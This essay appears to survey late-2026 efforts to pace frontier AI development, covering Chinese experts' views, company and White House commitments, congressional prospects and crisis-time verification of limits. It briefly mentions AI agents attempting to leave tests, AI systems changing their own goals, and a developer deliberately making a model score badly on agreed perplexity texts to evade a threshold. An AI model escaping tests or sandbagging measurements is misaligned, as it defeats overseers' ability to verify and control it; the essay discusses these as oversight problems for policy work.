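Some influential Chinese experts have rejected calls to slow AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong shortly after Amodei and Altman published new appeals for caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, put development first and wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a research institute on AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation,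 which has safety standards and compulsory incident reports but continues to innovate.

These experts acknowledge the danger. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who moderated the forum, said that recursive self-improvement had already begun, and the experts favoured cooperating with the United States on safety. They disagree with the American executives mainly about speed, so evidence of risk alone may not change their minds. But the two countries could start reporting incidents and checking risky systems without agreeing to slow down, and AI systems could help with both. The same methods might later help the countries to verify a limit.

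### Who has committed to what

Support for a slower pace grew in the second half of 2026, but it has produced few commitments:

| Event | Commitment |
|---|---|
| July: AI company employees publish *Pacing the Frontier* | None. The letter asks the US government to support work on tools for pacing |
| September: Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Anthropic promises to accept outside evaluators, and OpenAI promises to match it |
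| September: six companies sign a White House accord | The companies promise internal controls and an outside auditor, without legal force |
| November: Pachocki proposes common limits | None so far |
| November: Democrats win the midterm elections | None, but new laws become more likely |

Amodei's essay set out three steps: evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and global cooperation. According to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026), Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could take alone. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. The evaluators may find reasons to stop a project, but the promise does not oblige either company to stop it.

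The White House accord has more signatories but similar limitations. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes the arrangement as voluntary. The accord could give auditors useful experience, but it doesn't limit what the companies may build.

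Pachocki's proposal comes closest to a real limit. Business Standard reports that he wants developers to agree on thresholds they will not cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches "a certain concrete milestone". He has not said what the first limit should be or when it should start. Altman's endorsement of the idea does not amount to an agreement between companies.

The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If p₁ to p_N are the probabilities that the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

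perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, and one that gave them 50% would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so companies might agree not to train any model that scored below a certain value on a shared set of texts.

A simple program could calculate perplexity in a trusted execution environment without revealing the model's weights, so rivals would not have to rely on an AI auditor's judgement. But reinforcement learning can make a model better at research without making it better at predicting ordinary text, and a developer could deliberately make its model do badly on the agreed texts. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", which might cover these gaps. Deciding whether the milestone had been reached would be harder, because people would have to judge whether they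 understood AI systems well enough to continue.

As reported, none of these initiatives includes a specific task for AI systems. Evaluators and auditors could still use AI systems, for instance to search agents' logs for attempts to leave a test. AI systems could also do much of the research needed to reach Pachocki's milestone.

### Votes in the new Congress

The midterm elections changed what American law might require. Wiblin counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, the procedure by which a minority can block them. If Trump vetoed a bill, Congress could override him only with two-thirds majorities:

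| Goal | Votes needed | Republican votes needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Get past a Senate filibuster | 60 senators | 4 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 senators | 11 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 representatives | up to 40 |

Wiblin thinks 60 senators might support an AI bill, and he names three Republican senators who have already pushed for action. But he doubts that Congress could currently override a veto of any rules strong enough to slow the race. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic representative, has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA.

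Congress could take less ambitious steps sooner. Wiblin expects broad support for making companies protect their models from theft and for stronger action against chip smuggling, and perhaps for mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. Legislators could put money for a government AI regulator into a budget bill that Trump would find hard to veto. They could also question company staff under oath about which models their companies are training and how much compute they are using.

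Several of these measures would create work that suits AI systems. If companies had to report incidents, officials could use AI to sort thousands of reports and find those that describe the same failure. An investigator could use it to compare a company's testimony with its electricity bills. Such work might give legislators better reasons to vote for a limit, but they would still answer to voters, donors and party leaders.

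### What governments would use in a crisis

A shock could change these calculations. Wiblin guesses that it would take an event at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that could override him. Carlsmith warns against assuming that today's politics will last. He cites Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's comparison with the Second World War, when the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money.

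Some supporters of pacing expect a sudden change of this kind to look more like the Cuban missile crisis than an ordinary treaty negotiation. The crisis lasted 13 days, while the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took three years to negotiate and two more to come into force. In their scenario, a president who became alarmed about superintelligence would have perhaps two to four weeks to reach a first deal with AI companies and China. That deal might gain three months by restricting the few data centres large enough for the most dangerous training runs.

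Officials would have no time to learn how an unfamiliar device worked. They would rely on the spies, satellites, inspectors and export records they already trusted, and would accept crude and intrusive checks because the alternative was worse. Once they had a temporary deal, they would spend heavily on better verification. The field's small workforce might grow a hundredfold or more, and AI systems could do much of the engineering.

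If this is right, AI-built tools matter mainly in the second stage. Specialists should spend the time before a crisis on things that would work immediately, such as inspection routines, records of chip locations and advice on what to offer China. They could leave elaborate cryptographic proofs until governments are ready to pay for them.

But officials trust tools they have used before, so a tool has to exist before a crisis to be trusted in one. The scenario allows for this, since officials could use any new monitoring equipment that security agencies had already installed and understood. Extra money would also do less to speed up some of the work, such as developing electronics that both sides trust. If verification took two years, governments would have to extend a three-month deal seven times, and companies with restricted data centres would press them each time to let it lapse.

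Both arguments can be right about different tools. Governments can probably wait until after the first deal to develop a faster cryptographic proof, but they cannot produce in three months a network tap that has withstood two years of attacks by independent engineers. Pilots in ordinary data centres and domestic reports on the use of compute would help to build that record of testing now.

A record of reliable work would matter even more for AI systems, because the crisis might begin with something a new model had done. Governments would be reluctant to give inspection work to that model or closely related ones, and might switch them off. Governments would be more likely to use an older system that their analysts already knew, for example from years of sorting satellite images. Agencies that want AI help in the first weeks of a crisis would therefore have to choose such systems in advance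 and test them in mock inspections.
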